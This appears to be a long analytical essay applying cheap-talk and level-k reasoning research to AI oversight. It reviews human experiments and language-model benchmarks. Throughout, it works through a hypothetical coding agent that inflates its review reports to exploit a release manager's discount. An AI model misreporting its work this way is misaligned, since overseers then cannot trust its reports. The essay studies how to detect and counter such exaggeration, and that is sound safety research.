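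In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) designed an experiment to separate these causes. In their main treatment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two. Before choosing, teammates told each other what they expected the other side to do and why, which gave the researchers a written record of the players' beliefs. Another 80 students played alone to check whether playing in teams had an effect.

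In the first game, the sender sees a colour, blue or green, and can say "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then picks one of three actions. X is best for both players when the colour is blue. Y is best for the receiver when the colour is green but gives the sender only 10 points. Z gives each of them 50 points whatever the colour. In equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver always picks Z. Real receivers averaged 57.6 points, more than the 50 from always picking Z, so the messages conveyed some information.

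The experiment tested the rival explanations in several ways:

- **Dislike of lying.** In a later task the students reported a dice roll, and higher reports paid more. Only 28 percent reported truthfully. Students who told the truth about the dice were somewhat more likely to avoid an outright lie in the colour game (89 percent against 75 percent), but not significantly more likely to name the true colour.
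- **Concern for the other side.** Players knew whether a round would count towards their opponents' pay, and this made no significant difference to how they behaved.
- **Strategy.** Senders chose the message that would pay them most, given what they expected the receivers to do, in 85 percent of cases. Of the true messages, 93 percent were also the most profitable choice.

Lafky and colleagues conclude that differences in strategic thinking are the main cause of overcommunication. On their evidence, much of the apparent honesty in these games comes from people saying what they expect will benefit them.

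Their data on receivers also show how easily an observer can mistake good judgement for credulity. In 59 percent of cases the receiver chose the action that would be best if the message were literally true. After "Blue", that action is X, and 62 percent chose it. But the message "Blue" was true 75 percent of the time. At those odds X earns 62.5 points on average, compared with 50 for Z, so a receiver who compared these averages would choose X, just as one who simply believed the message would.

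The two kinds of reader respond differently to "Either". The statement is always true, so its literal meaning gives the receiver no information. Senders used it to avoid admitting that the colour was green, as it was in 92 percent of these cases. A receiver who recognised this would choose Y and earn about 74 points on average. Almost half of receivers chose Z and earned 50. Readers need to make the same kind of inference when an AI agent's report leaves out how many files the agent read.

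Overall, receivers made the best choice given their own stated beliefs in about 60 percent of cases. In about 20 percent, they took the message literally even though this went against those beliefs.

In a second game, the players' interests were completely opposed, as in Crawford's game of shortcuts and inspections. The sender announced that it would play H or T, but was free to play either. The receiver chose at the same time and won by picking the opposite of the sender's choice. Senders expected the receiver to believe them in 64 percent of cases. But receivers picked T 55 percent of the time after "H" and 65 percent of the time after "T", a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have been ignoring the messages, or Believers and Inverters may have cancelled each other out. Either way, senders overestimated how credulous receivers were, which suggests that a sender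 can be wrong to count on a large majority of Believers.

*Are We Strategically Naïve or Guided by Trust and Trustworthiness* (Li, Özer and Subramanian, 2022) reached a different conclusion about the role of trust. It reanalysed an experiment in which a supplier tells a retailer how well a product is likely to sell. The supplier wants as much shelf space as possible, whatever the true demand. The supplier can choose from 81 messages, and the retailer from 181 responses.

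The theories predict different behavior in this setting. A level-1 supplier who expects the retailer to believe it would always announce the highest demand, because it always wants more shelf space. A level-1 retailer would expect that and learn nothing from the announcement. Moderate exaggeration and moderate belief fit better with a supplier who dislikes large lies and a retailer who expects some honesty. Li and colleagues compared how well each model fitted individual choices, predicted new ones and recovered the effect of a change in the experiment. They found that the model based on trust and trustworthiness was the dominant explanation.

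The two studies conflict less about receivers than about senders. Lafky and colleagues found that receivers mostly act on their beliefs about the sender, and trust can be one of those beliefs. A retailer who expects suppliers to be fairly honest, and orders accordingly, is thinking strategically from a trusting starting point. Li and colleagues also note that theories are hard to tell apart when players have few options, and the colour game had only three messages. The evidence for trust is stronger where readers can partly believe a message.

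### Why trust and shallow reasoning call for different remedies

A trusting reader and a discounting reader can respond to the same report in almost the same way. Suppose the release manager expects an average review to be worth 3 and gives the agent's report a weight of t. The manager's reliance is then

A = tM + (1 − t)·3.

With t = ½, a report of 4 leads to reliance of 3.5. An agent that knows t can exploit this rule as easily as a fixed discount. If the review deserves a 3 and the bias is 1, the agent reports 5 and the manager settles on 4, which is what the agent wants. So the level-k argument holds whether the manager is trusting or shallow, provided the rule stays fixed.

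The difference appears when the manager learns something new about the agent. Suppose the manager learns how accurate the agent's past reports were, and the next report is again a 4.

| Kind of reader | At first | Past reports were accurate | Past reports were 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Subtracts 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusts by half | 3.5 | Moves towards 4 | Moves towards 3 |
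| Sophisticated | Depends on prior beliefs | 4 | 2 |

The trusting reader responds to evidence, but a manager who stops trusting the agent only returns to the average of 3. To get to 2, the manager has to work out how the agent exaggerates and reverse it. The detectives in the crumb experiment similarly became less certain when they learned that a suspect might be misleading them.

Li and colleagues argue that the two explanations also call for different remedies. If trust drives behavior, organisations can improve communication by making people less vulnerable and less uncertain about each other. If shallow reasoning drives it, they have to rely less on cheap talk or back it with monitoring, verification, contracts or penalties. For AI oversight, the second remedy is safer because checking a report protects both trusting readers and shallow reasoners, while encouraging trust helps only when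 the agent deserves it.

*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) combined a computational model with an online experiment and found that attempts at deception easily undermine trust. But senders can build trust with truthful messages and later exploit it to deceive.

### When the sender is an AI

All of these experiments used human senders, so they support the first premise for AI only by analogy. Some of their findings should carry over, because in both cases the receiver reads a claim, suspects a motive and has to choose how much to rely on the claim. Three differences could change the result.

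First, nobody tells an overseer the size of the bias. The students knew it exactly, and at a bias of 2 they still gained nothing from the messages. A manager who hears only that training may have rewarded agreeable reports knows much less, so that warning is unlikely to be enough.

Expectations about honesty may also transfer badly from humans to AI. People may trust messages because most people they have dealt with dislike lying. How far an AI system shares that dislike depends on its training, and training on human approval can make a system more convincing when it is wrong. Readers may also expect an AI to reason more or less deeply than a person would.

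The third difference is that discounting can itself be a mistake, because many AI reports are accurate. If an honest agent reports the true thoroughness of the review, from 1 to 5, a manager who subtracts one point but never goes below 1 averages 94 points under the payoffs from the Caltech game. A manager who believes the report earns 110. Believing an agent that inflates every report by a point also yields an average of 94.

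Suppose the manager cannot tell which kind of agent wrote the report, and the agent does not adjust to the manager. Let p be the probability that the agent inflates the report by one point. Believing the report earns 94p + 110(1 − p) on average, and subtracting one point earns 106p + 94(1 − p). Subtracting is better only when p is above 16/28, or about 57 percent. A manager who discounts every AI report after reading about a few failures could easily end up worse off than one who believes them all.

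A high acceptance rate is therefore also weak evidence for the first premise. People who usually follow an AI's advice may be credulous, or they may have noticed that it is usually right. People who often reject good advice may be applying a fixed discount, or they may distrust AI altogether. To tell these readers apart, an experiment has to vary the quality of the AI's work independently of what it reports, as the cheap-talk games do. It also has to show people the AI's record and test whether they then read the next report differently, which believers and fixed discounters would not do.

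### Evaluators with time and tools

The receivers in these games were university students with at most a few hours' practice. They could judge only from the sender's message and what they knew about the payoffs. A casual user who asks an AI system for a recommendation and acts on the answer is in a similar position but usually knows less about the sender's motives. A modified form of the premise is plausible for such users. Most of them probably rely on the message to a degree that depends only weakly on how the sender behaves, rather than believing everything or applying one exact discount.

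A trained evaluator can avoid relying on cheap talk by checking each report against the log, as Smyth and colleagues did, and then doesn't have to guess whether to subtract one point or two. The eye-tracking results suggest that this kind of evidence can be more useful than any improvement in how people read the message itself, as long as the sender hasn't learned to shape the trace.

The protection covers only what the evaluator checks. An evaluator who can read every log but has ten minutes to approve a release will rely on a summary for most of the work. Spending an hour opening a random sample of the files that the agent claims to have reviewed would probably do more good than training the evaluator to discount the summary more. The students knew the size of the bias and still gained nothing from the messages when it was large, and twenty rounds of practice barely helped.

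## What makes one side reason deeper than the other

The argument's second premise is that the AI's behaviour lies one step beyond the rule the overseer uses. An AI system can work through far more steps than a busy manager can, but a player's level reflects its guess about the other side as well as its ability. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), which models two competing firms, uses level as the measure of a player's rationality, on the grounds that a higher level requires more cognitive ability and computing power. Even so, a very able player can have good reason to act at a low level because of its guess about the other side.

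### Four kinds of depth

One player may reason deeper than another because it can carry out more steps of reasoning, believes the other side takes more steps, has more to gain from thinking further, or knows more about how the other side behaves. An AI could be able to carry out far more steps than its human overseers without knowing any more about their behavior than they know about its behavior.

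Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, use a game that makes differences in depth of reasoning easy to see. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens, and if both name the same number, they each get 10 extra. A player who ignores strategy names 20. A level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player names 18, and each further level names one number lower, down to 11.

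Suppose a player who can follow the whole chain meets someone who says 20. Saying 19 earns 39 tokens and saying 11 earns only 11, so the player should act at level 1, even though it could take nine steps. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) accounts for this by describing a player with a capacity and a separate level. The level can never exceed the capacity but can fall well below it.

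If some opponents say 20 and the rest say 19, a player who knows the proportions should say 18 when more than 70 percent of opponents say 19, and 19 otherwise. No number below 18 is worth choosing. An AI that knows how many of its overseers believe reports and how many discount them is likewise a Sophisticated player. It needs one good reply to the actual mix rather than a long chain of reasoning.

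Better information can make a player look shallower. In the guessing game, a standard test of strategic depth, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33, and a level-2 player who expects only level-1 opponents picks 22. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) lets players of the same depth differ in how accurately they see the mix of levels below them. If two in five of those lower players are at level 0 and the rest are at level 1, a level-2 player who knows this picks 27, which is closer to the level-1 choice than 22 is.

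Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, note that a self-driving car with a fixed level can decide badly when it is wrong about the other driver's level. Their controller instead estimates the probability that the other driver is at each level, updates these estimates as the other car moves, and plans for all the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

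The second premise therefore depends heavily on the third, that the AI can find out which rule it faces. Without that information, extra capacity may only lead an agent to overshoot.

### When another step is worth the effort

Alaoui and Penta's model explains why the same person might think further on one occasion than another. Each step of reasoning k has a value v(k), which depends on the game's payoffs, and a cost c(k), which reflects how hard the player finds it. The player continues as long as the next step's value is at least equal to its cost. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* describes the value as essentially the largest improvement in payoff that another step could bring.

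The stopping point is the player's cognitive bound, but the player may act at a lower level. In the simplest version of the model, where players agree about each other's abilities,

level played = the smaller of (own bound) and (the other side's bound + 1).

Alaoui and Penta wrote the model for games in which both players choose at once, so applying it to an AI's reports is an extension. Suppose each step of reasoning is worth 6 points to the release manager, and the first three steps take 2, 5 and 9 points of effort. The manager takes two steps and subtracts 2b from the agent's report. If the release is due in ten minutes and each step takes twice as much effort, the manager stops after one step and subtracts only b.

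An agent with ample computing power has no such limit. If it knows that the manager takes one step, it acts at level 2 and reports S + 2b, and the manager relies on the review too much, by an amount b. More computing power would change nothing, since the agent can already reason past level 2 and stops there because the manager takes only one step.

The company could raise the manager's stakes until each step was worth 12 points. Even the hurried manager would then take two steps and subtract 2b. An agent still at level 2 would no longer mislead the manager, but one that noticed the change would move to level 3 and mislead the manager again. The stakes must be the manager's own, because a manager whose pay and reputation do not depend on defects has little reason to take another step, even if the company could lose millions.

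A player's choice also depends on what it thinks the other side believes. In one of Alaoui and Penta's examples, a player can take five steps of reasoning and the opponent can take three, but the opponent thinks the player can take only one. The opponent therefore acts at level 2, and the player needs only level 3 to respond. A capable manager who mistakes the agent for a simple tool could likewise read its reports less critically than they are able to.

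Players in the model look only one step ahead, since they can't know what they have not yet thought of. Suppose the first step of reasoning takes 2 units of effort and the second takes 7, but the second reveals the pattern and makes every later step effortless. A player who values each step at 6 units of effort stops after the first. When reports are inflated, the pattern is easy to explain, because each level adds another b. A manager who understands it can subtract any multiple of b, but still has to know which multiple is right.

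Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. When they raised the bonus for naming a number one below the opponent's from 20 tokens to 80, students chose lower numbers, as the model predicts. The researchers also told students whether their opponent studied sciences or humanities, or had scored high or low on a test of logic puzzles. The results again fitted the model, which predicts that people act at a higher level against opponents they consider more sophisticated, although their own bound stays the same. Beliefs about the opponent made more difference when the bonus was small.

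The larger bonus could have led some students to choose lower numbers without making them think any harder. A student might expect 60 percent of opponents to say 19 and the rest to say 20. With a bonus of 20, saying 19 earns 33 tokens on average and saying 18 earns 30. With a bonus of 80, saying 19 earns 57 and saying 18 earns 66. The student should then switch from 19 to 18 without having learned anything new about the game. The larger bonus also applied to both players, so some students may have chosen lower numbers because they expected their opponents to think harder.

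### Does a person have a level?

If depth of reasoning were a stable trait, a company could test its managers once and assign the deepest thinkers to the riskiest reviews. Georganas and colleagues looked for such a trait in 116 Ohio State University students, who played ten games without learning the results until the end. In four "undercutting" games, a player usually won by naming the number just below the opponent's. In the other six, which were two-player guessing games, the best guess was a fixed multiple of the opponent's guess.

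| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games with guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level was fairly stable across the undercutting games and barely stable across the guessing games, and their level in one family of games did not help predict their level in the other. When one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, the order was slightly more likely to reverse in the guessing games than to stay the same.

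The students also took short tests of general intelligence, memory, reflection and the ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Their scores generally did not predict their levels of reasoning. Level-2 players earned the most, more than players at higher levels, because most of their opponents were at level 1.

Some of the instability may come from how levels are measured. Georganas and colleagues point out that the usual statistical procedure tends to label random choices in the guessing games as level 1. Only 14 percent of their students' guesses exactly matched the choice predicted for some level, compared with 49 percent in an earlier experiment with the same kind of game. Students in the earlier experiment had to pass a test on working out best replies to take part, and Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted them to reason in steps.

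A manager's score on a general reasoning test is thus a poor guide to how the manager will read an agent's report. Results from the undercutting games suggest that the manager's handling of very similar reports may be a better guide. Training can change how people approach such a task, but people who learn to reason in steps still have to work out how many steps the agent takes.

### Levels measured in language models

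*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to language models. It had six models play 15 games with two or three options per player, for 30 rounds each, then estimated the mix of levels, from 0 to 3, that best explained each model's choices. The table gives the average level under its level-k estimate. In the "chat" version, a model first discussed the game with another copy of itself acting as adviser. In the "memory" version, it saw the choices and payoffs from all earlier rounds.

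| Model | Baseline | Chat | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 |

Chat lowered the measured level of every model except DeepSeek-V3, and memory raised it for all six. Memory gave the models more information about their opponents without changing their ability, so a higher level with memory doesn't necessarily mean a greater capacity for reasoning. The ranking also depends on the statistical method. Under a second estimate, in which players at each level respond to a mix of all lower levels, Llama fell from first place to third and its baseline level dropped to 0.75.

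Changing the procedure can have an even larger effect. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 predict the other players' moves before choosing its own. To reach higher levels, it first predicted what those players would expect, and so on. In a guessing game, this raised the measured depth from 0.25 to 1.89, close to the 1.91 of newspaper readers who entered a similar contest. In a ten-round game with five players and a target of 0.8 times the average, the model won 65 percent of rounds on average with a two-level version of the method, compared with 16 percent when it answered directly.

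All these models are now outdated. Neither study tested newer models that reason at length before answering, so their results provide little evidence about the depth of current AI. The results from recursive prompts show that making a model write out more steps can greatly increase its measured depth. A model trained to reason at length might take those steps unprompted, but it would still need to stop at the right point.

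Newer tests try to separate these abilities. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B in four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt describes how deeply the opponent reasons, so the model only has to work out its reply. In the other, the model sees only a sample of the opponent's past choices and has to infer the level itself. A model could do well in the first condition and badly in the second, which would mean that it could reason deeply enough but didn't know the opponent's level. Every model that supports extended reasoning uses it, so the results show how well such models perform with it, but not how much it contributes.

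A correct choice may also come from something other than step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a model may recognise the type of game and retrieve a suitable level rather than compute one from the payoffs. It also hypothesises that larger models reason more deeply. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) observes that earlier tests look for strategic reasoning in language models without isolating the mechanism behind it. A model shown a falling series of guesses could just continue the trend.

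The mechanism matters for predicting an agent's reports, because an agent that retrieves its level by type of game might not adjust when a particular manager starts discounting them. People's levels didn't carry over from undercutting games to guessing games, so there is little reason to assume that a model's level in an abstract game will carry over to its reports about code.

### What people expect from an AI opponent

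How deeply an overseer reasons depends partly on what they expect from the AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested these expectations with 72 students, who played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2.

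Students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models than against people, by an average of 18 points, while over a third chose a higher one, by about 7 points. Much of the drop in the average came from more students choosing zero, the equilibrium that unlimited reasoning leads to. The share who did so was 4.2 percent against people and 15.3 percent against the models.

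Barak and Costa-Gomes report that 36 percent of the strongest strategic thinkers chose zero against the models, compared with 10 percent of the other students. They identified the stronger group partly by whether students had found the winning strategy in a simpler two-player game. The evidence for this difference is weak because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and the paper is inconsistent about the group's size. It gives the size as 16.7 percent of the sample in one place, which would be 12 students, and as 17 students in another.

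The order of the games may also have contributed, because everyone played against people first and could have understood the game better by the time they faced the models. When the researchers excluded the one session that began with the three-player game, the difference in average choices fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Students in the remaining sessions still chose zero more often against the models (16.7 percent of the time) than against people (5.6 percent).

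Both models had chosen 50. The students who expected them to reason all the way to zero had greatly overestimated them, but this did not hurt their chances, because any number below 50 would have beaten both models. AI systems can also overestimate how rational people are. Overestimating an AI can do more harm in oversight, where a manager who expects strategic exaggeration from an honest agent will discount accurate reports.

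Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Another four said they expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose zero and share the prize. Both expectations lead to the same choice in this game, but a manager reading an agent's report has reason to discount it if they expect a clever agent with different interests, and reason to believe it if they expect a cooperative one.

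Suppose the manager thinks the agent is honest with probability h and otherwise inflates its report by kb. If the report is equally likely in either case and losses grow with the square of the error, the manager should subtract (1 − h)kb from the report.

| Manager's view of the agent | h | k | Subtracts, when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, as likely honest as not | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clever, as likely honest as not | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
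| Clever and probably honest | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |

The third manager thinks more highly of the agent's reasoning than the first does, but trusts its reports more. So whether a reputation for intelligence makes overseers more wary depends on whether they also come to believe that the AI is on their side. The guessing game didn't test this, because no player had to decide whether to believe a message. But a few students mentioned cooperation, which suggests that some people will assume an AI is well-intentioned as well as intelligent, even in a contest that gives it no reason to cooperate. If overseers do the same, they could check an AI less when they expect it to be more capable.

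### When the ranking is an assumption

Some studies assign different levels to people and AI systems without measuring those levels. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) treats the human as the deeper player. In its experiment, 80 workers from software and IT services defended a simulated computer network for 40 rounds. In each round, the worker chose one of six points to protect while an attacking program chose one to target. The program learned from its rewards by trial and error.

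The researchers placed the human at level 1 and the program at level 0 because they assumed a human defender would be more sophisticated than a bot. They state that they are not claiming people actually played at level 1. Half the participants also saw forecasts from this model of where the attack was likely to lead. The forecasts did not produce a statistically reliable increase in how much data participants protected.

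In the last ten rounds, people protected slightly more than the two automated defenders did, but the gaps were small and the researchers do not treat them as evidence of level-1 reasoning. The score also combines rounds in which the attacker behaved very differently, moving at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten rounds but only 8 percent of the time in the last ten.

The program was at level 0 because it had no model of the defender, but it could still adapt. If defenders kept protecting the same point, it could learn from rewards to attack elsewhere, as a player who had predicted their choices would. By the same definition, a coding agent that had learned only from which reports people accepted would be at level 0, even if it always inflated its reports by exactly b more than the manager discounted them.

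## Whether AI can estimate human reasoning levels from data

To exploit a manager's discount, an agent has to know how large the discount is. The argument's third premise is that the agent can find out. This could mean that it knows how common believers and discounters are among managers, that it knows which kind this particular manager is, or that it can predict how the manager will read a kind of report that is new to both of them. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others, just as a pollster can forecast an election without knowing how any one person will vote.

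### Predicting what most people will do

The best evidence on populations comes from *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), in which Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States across 2,416 different games. In each game, two players saw a table of what each could earn, then chose between two options at the same time. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback between games, so the data reflect how people play a game they haven't seen before.

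The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option. They then scored other models on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than chance and 100 means predicting as well as the network.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 22 |
| Everyone at level 1, same amount of noise in every game | 82 |
| Everyone at level 2, noise varies by game | 96 |
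| Mix of levels, both mix and noise vary by game | 97 |

"Noise" here means that people usually choose the option that looks better to them, but not always. If option A looks better than B by D points, a person chooses A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−ηD)),

where a smaller η means more noise. With an advantage of 10 points, 95 percent of people choose A when η is 0.3, but only 73 percent do when η is 0.1. (All the models in the table except equilibrium also allow for people's dislike of risk.)

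A simple level-1 model predicts people's choices far better than equilibrium does. Most of the remaining improvement comes from knowing in which games people will make mistakes. Letting the mix of levels vary from game to game adds only one more point. A very large dataset therefore helped researchers predict how reliably people act on their reasoning much more than it helped them estimate how many steps of reasoning people take.

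People's choices were noisier in complex games, meaning they followed the payoffs less closely, and people took longer to decide. Zhu and colleagues measured complexity with an index built from features such as how difficult the trade-offs between the options are, how many steps of reasoning lead to equilibrium, and how much the payoffs vary. Both patterns held in a second experiment with 1,008 new participants and 500 new games, where people also felt less sure of their choices in complex games. The index correlated only weakly with decision time and uncertainty, between 0.21 and 0.24.

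By analogy, a long report on an unfamiliar system should make a manager's response less predictable. But if the manager's reliance scatters evenly around M − d, the agent's best report is still S + b + d, and the scatter lowers both sides' payoffs by the same amount. Complexity would help the agent only if it also changed the average response, for example by discouraging the manager from opening the log.

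The network also had the exact value of every payoff. Zhu and colleagues caution that outside the laboratory, outcomes and other people's intentions are often ambiguous. An agent using such a model on its manager would first have to estimate what the manager stood to gain or lose. Because the model describes only differences between games, it would make the same prediction for every manager in the same position.

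Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, covers a much wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned an open model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. Critics object that accurate prediction doesn't show that Centaur reproduces the mental processes behind the choices. A sender could still use Centaur to predict a reader's choices without reproducing those processes, as long as the reader's task resembled the experiments. The objection matters more when the task changes, because a model that relies on surface regularities may fail without them.

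### Following one person from round to round

A program has to observe an individual to classify them. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that does this in a simple game. The program hides a treasure on the left or the right, and a person chooses where to dig, winning a coin for choosing the same side and losing one otherwise. Anyone who picks at random breaks even on average, so the program can profit only if the person's choices follow a pattern. Claude Shannon's 1953 "mind-reading machine" for the same game looked for habits in how people responded to earlier results, while the 2019 program looks for levels of reasoning.

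| Person's level | Where the person digs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Where the treasure was last time |
| 1 | The side they did not choose last time |
| 2 | Where the treasure was not last time |
| 3 | The side they chose last time |

A level-0 person expects the program to repeat its last move. A level-1 person assumes that the program expects them to repeat their own last move and will hide the treasure on the other side, so they switch sides. Level 4 leads to the same choice as level 0 and the cycle repeats, so the program needs to track only four classes.

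In each round, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It starts with a probability for each class. Because people may change level, it also keeps probabilities for how likely the person is to switch after a win or a loss.
2. It predicts the person's next move, allowing a 5 percent chance that they depart from their level's rule.
3. It chooses a side, favouring the one where it expects the person not to dig.
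4. After seeing the person's choice, it raises the probability of the levels that predicted the choice and lowers the others.

For example, a person has just won by digging on the left. After allowing for switching, the program gives a combined probability of 60 percent to levels 0 and 3, which predict left again, and 40 percent to levels 1 and 2, which predict right. The chance of left is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59 percent. If the person does dig on the left, the combined probability of levels 0 and 3 rises to 0.57/0.59, or about 97 percent.

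After a win, levels 0 and 3 lead to the same move, so this round provides no evidence about which of the two the person is at. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 lead to the same move, and so do levels 2 and 3. The program can tell all four levels apart only by combining data from rounds after wins and rounds after losses, and only if the person stays at one level for long enough.

The program does not always play the best reply. In the example, it hides the treasure on the right 59 percent of the time, matching the probability that the person will dig on the left. By its own estimates, it wins 52 percent of such rounds this way, whereas always choosing the right would win 59 percent. Tian and colleagues accept the lower win rate because the randomness makes it harder for the person to work out the program's method.

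Thirty volunteers played 150 rounds against the level-based program and 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that the two differed. The level-based program beat 27 of them, while the random one roughly broke even on average.

These results show that people's choices were predictable, but not that the program had measured how deeply they reasoned. Someone who alternates between left and right matches the level-1 rule perfectly without thinking about the program. The researchers also ran the program against simulated players who followed the level model exactly. It won only slightly faster than it had against people, which they treat as indirect evidence for the model. A stronger test would have compared the program with a pattern-finder like Shannon's on the same volunteers.

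Some people may not have a reasoning level for an AI to estimate. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi propose that playing well in repeated competition requires a shift from learning which choices are rewarded to forming beliefs about the opponent, and that some people may not make this shift. A manager who relies on reports a little more after every smooth release is learning from rewards. An agent could predict what this manager will do next, but the prediction would soon go out of date.

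### What language models infer from past moves

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* tested four language models on a similar task. Each model could look up 30 past moves by a simulated opponent and had to act exactly one level deeper than that opponent. The table compares these results with those from the condition in which the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. Each range runs from the worst model to the best.

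| Game | Correct with a description | Correct from 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player undercutting | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player undercutting | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction where losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The figures for past moves come from the condition in which the simulated opponents made the fewest random choices, and accuracy was lower when they made more. In the auction, most wrong answers were close to the target, and 78 to 90 percent of answers fell within one level of it.

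The models also tended to make choices several steps too deep against level-0 players, the simplest opponents, although their written reasoning accurately identified these players from their past moves. An agent with the same habit might recognise that its manager believes every report and still inflate the next one as if the manager were sceptical.

The very low scores in the last game partly reflect the test's definition of a correct answer. Each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the player with the smaller demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player demands 20, a level-1 player 19 and a level-2 player 18, so only 18 counts as correct against a level-1 opponent.

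But the simulated level-1 opponent chooses with some randomness and often demands 18, 17 or 16. Under the formula that generated its moves, demanding 18 against this opponent earns about 6 points on average, while demanding 15 earns between 10 and 11. A model that replied well to the moves it saw would therefore have received no credit. A sender needs a good reply to the reader's behavior, and it can find one without correctly identifying the reader's level.

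### When two levels produce the same choice

According to the same paper, any test of depth must make every level in the range of interest lead to a different choice. Its example of a test that fails this condition is a bargaining game in which two players each ask for part of a collection of items and get what they asked for only if their requests are compatible.

If the collection is five books and three pens, a level-0 player might ask for three books and one pen. A level-1 player expects this and asks for the remaining two books and two pens. A level-2 player expects the level-1 request and asks for what it would leave, three books and one pen, which is the same request the level-0 player made.

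An observer might start with a 50 percent probability that a player is at level 0, 30 percent for level 1 and 20 percent for level 2. A request for three books and one pen rules out level 1, which raises the probability of level 0 to 50/70, or 71 percent, and that of level 2 to 29 percent. More requests like it would not change these figures, because players at levels 0 and 2 are equally likely to make each one, so only a different game could distinguish the two levels.

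It can be equally hard to identify how much a manager discounts reports. A level-k receiver responds to a report M by choosing A = M − kb, so when the agent and the manager want the same thing (b = 0), managers at every level take the report at face value. An agent that has watched the manager handle only such reports has learned nothing about how the manager discounts. Differences between managers can also disappear at the ends of the scale. On a scale that starts at 1, a manager who subtracts one point and one who subtracts two both respond to a report of 2 by choosing 1.

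Different rules can also lead to the same choice. One manager might subtract one point from every report, while another averages the report with an expected score of 3. Both choose 4 after a report of 5, but after a report of 3, the first chooses 2 and the second chooses 3. An agent that always reports 5 will never find out which manager it has, so heavy inflation deprives it of some of the evidence it would need to inflate more precisely.

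This ambiguity does not necessarily protect the manager. If two rules give the same response to every report the agent will ever write, the agent does not need to tell them apart. The difference matters when the rules give different responses to a new kind of report. After hundreds of routine releases, an agent may predict the manager's response to the next one very well but still have to guess the response to a report on a security breach.

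### Assuming that people are more rational than they are

In an unfamiliar setting, an agent has to rely partly on general assumptions about people, and a good theory can help. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories* (2025) found that a model combining behavioural theory with machine learning predicted decisions in new experimental settings better than direct generalisation from the data did. Level-k theory is of limited help here because a person's level in one kind of game does little to predict their level in another.

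Language models also seem to overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems for which they already knew people's choices.

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option and only 0.61 with what people chose. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had chosen.

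People also overestimate each other's rationality. In a second task, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's and people's inferences about someone's preferences from that person's choices, and found a correlation of 0.97. A model that overestimates human rationality may therefore seem to human judges to understand people well, because they share the error.

Researchers at HSE University in Russia found a similar bias when they compared human and AI play in the guessing game, which, unlike a choice between gambles, involves opponents (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025, *Strategizing with AI*). According to the university's summary, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played new versions of 16 experiments that other researchers had run with people.

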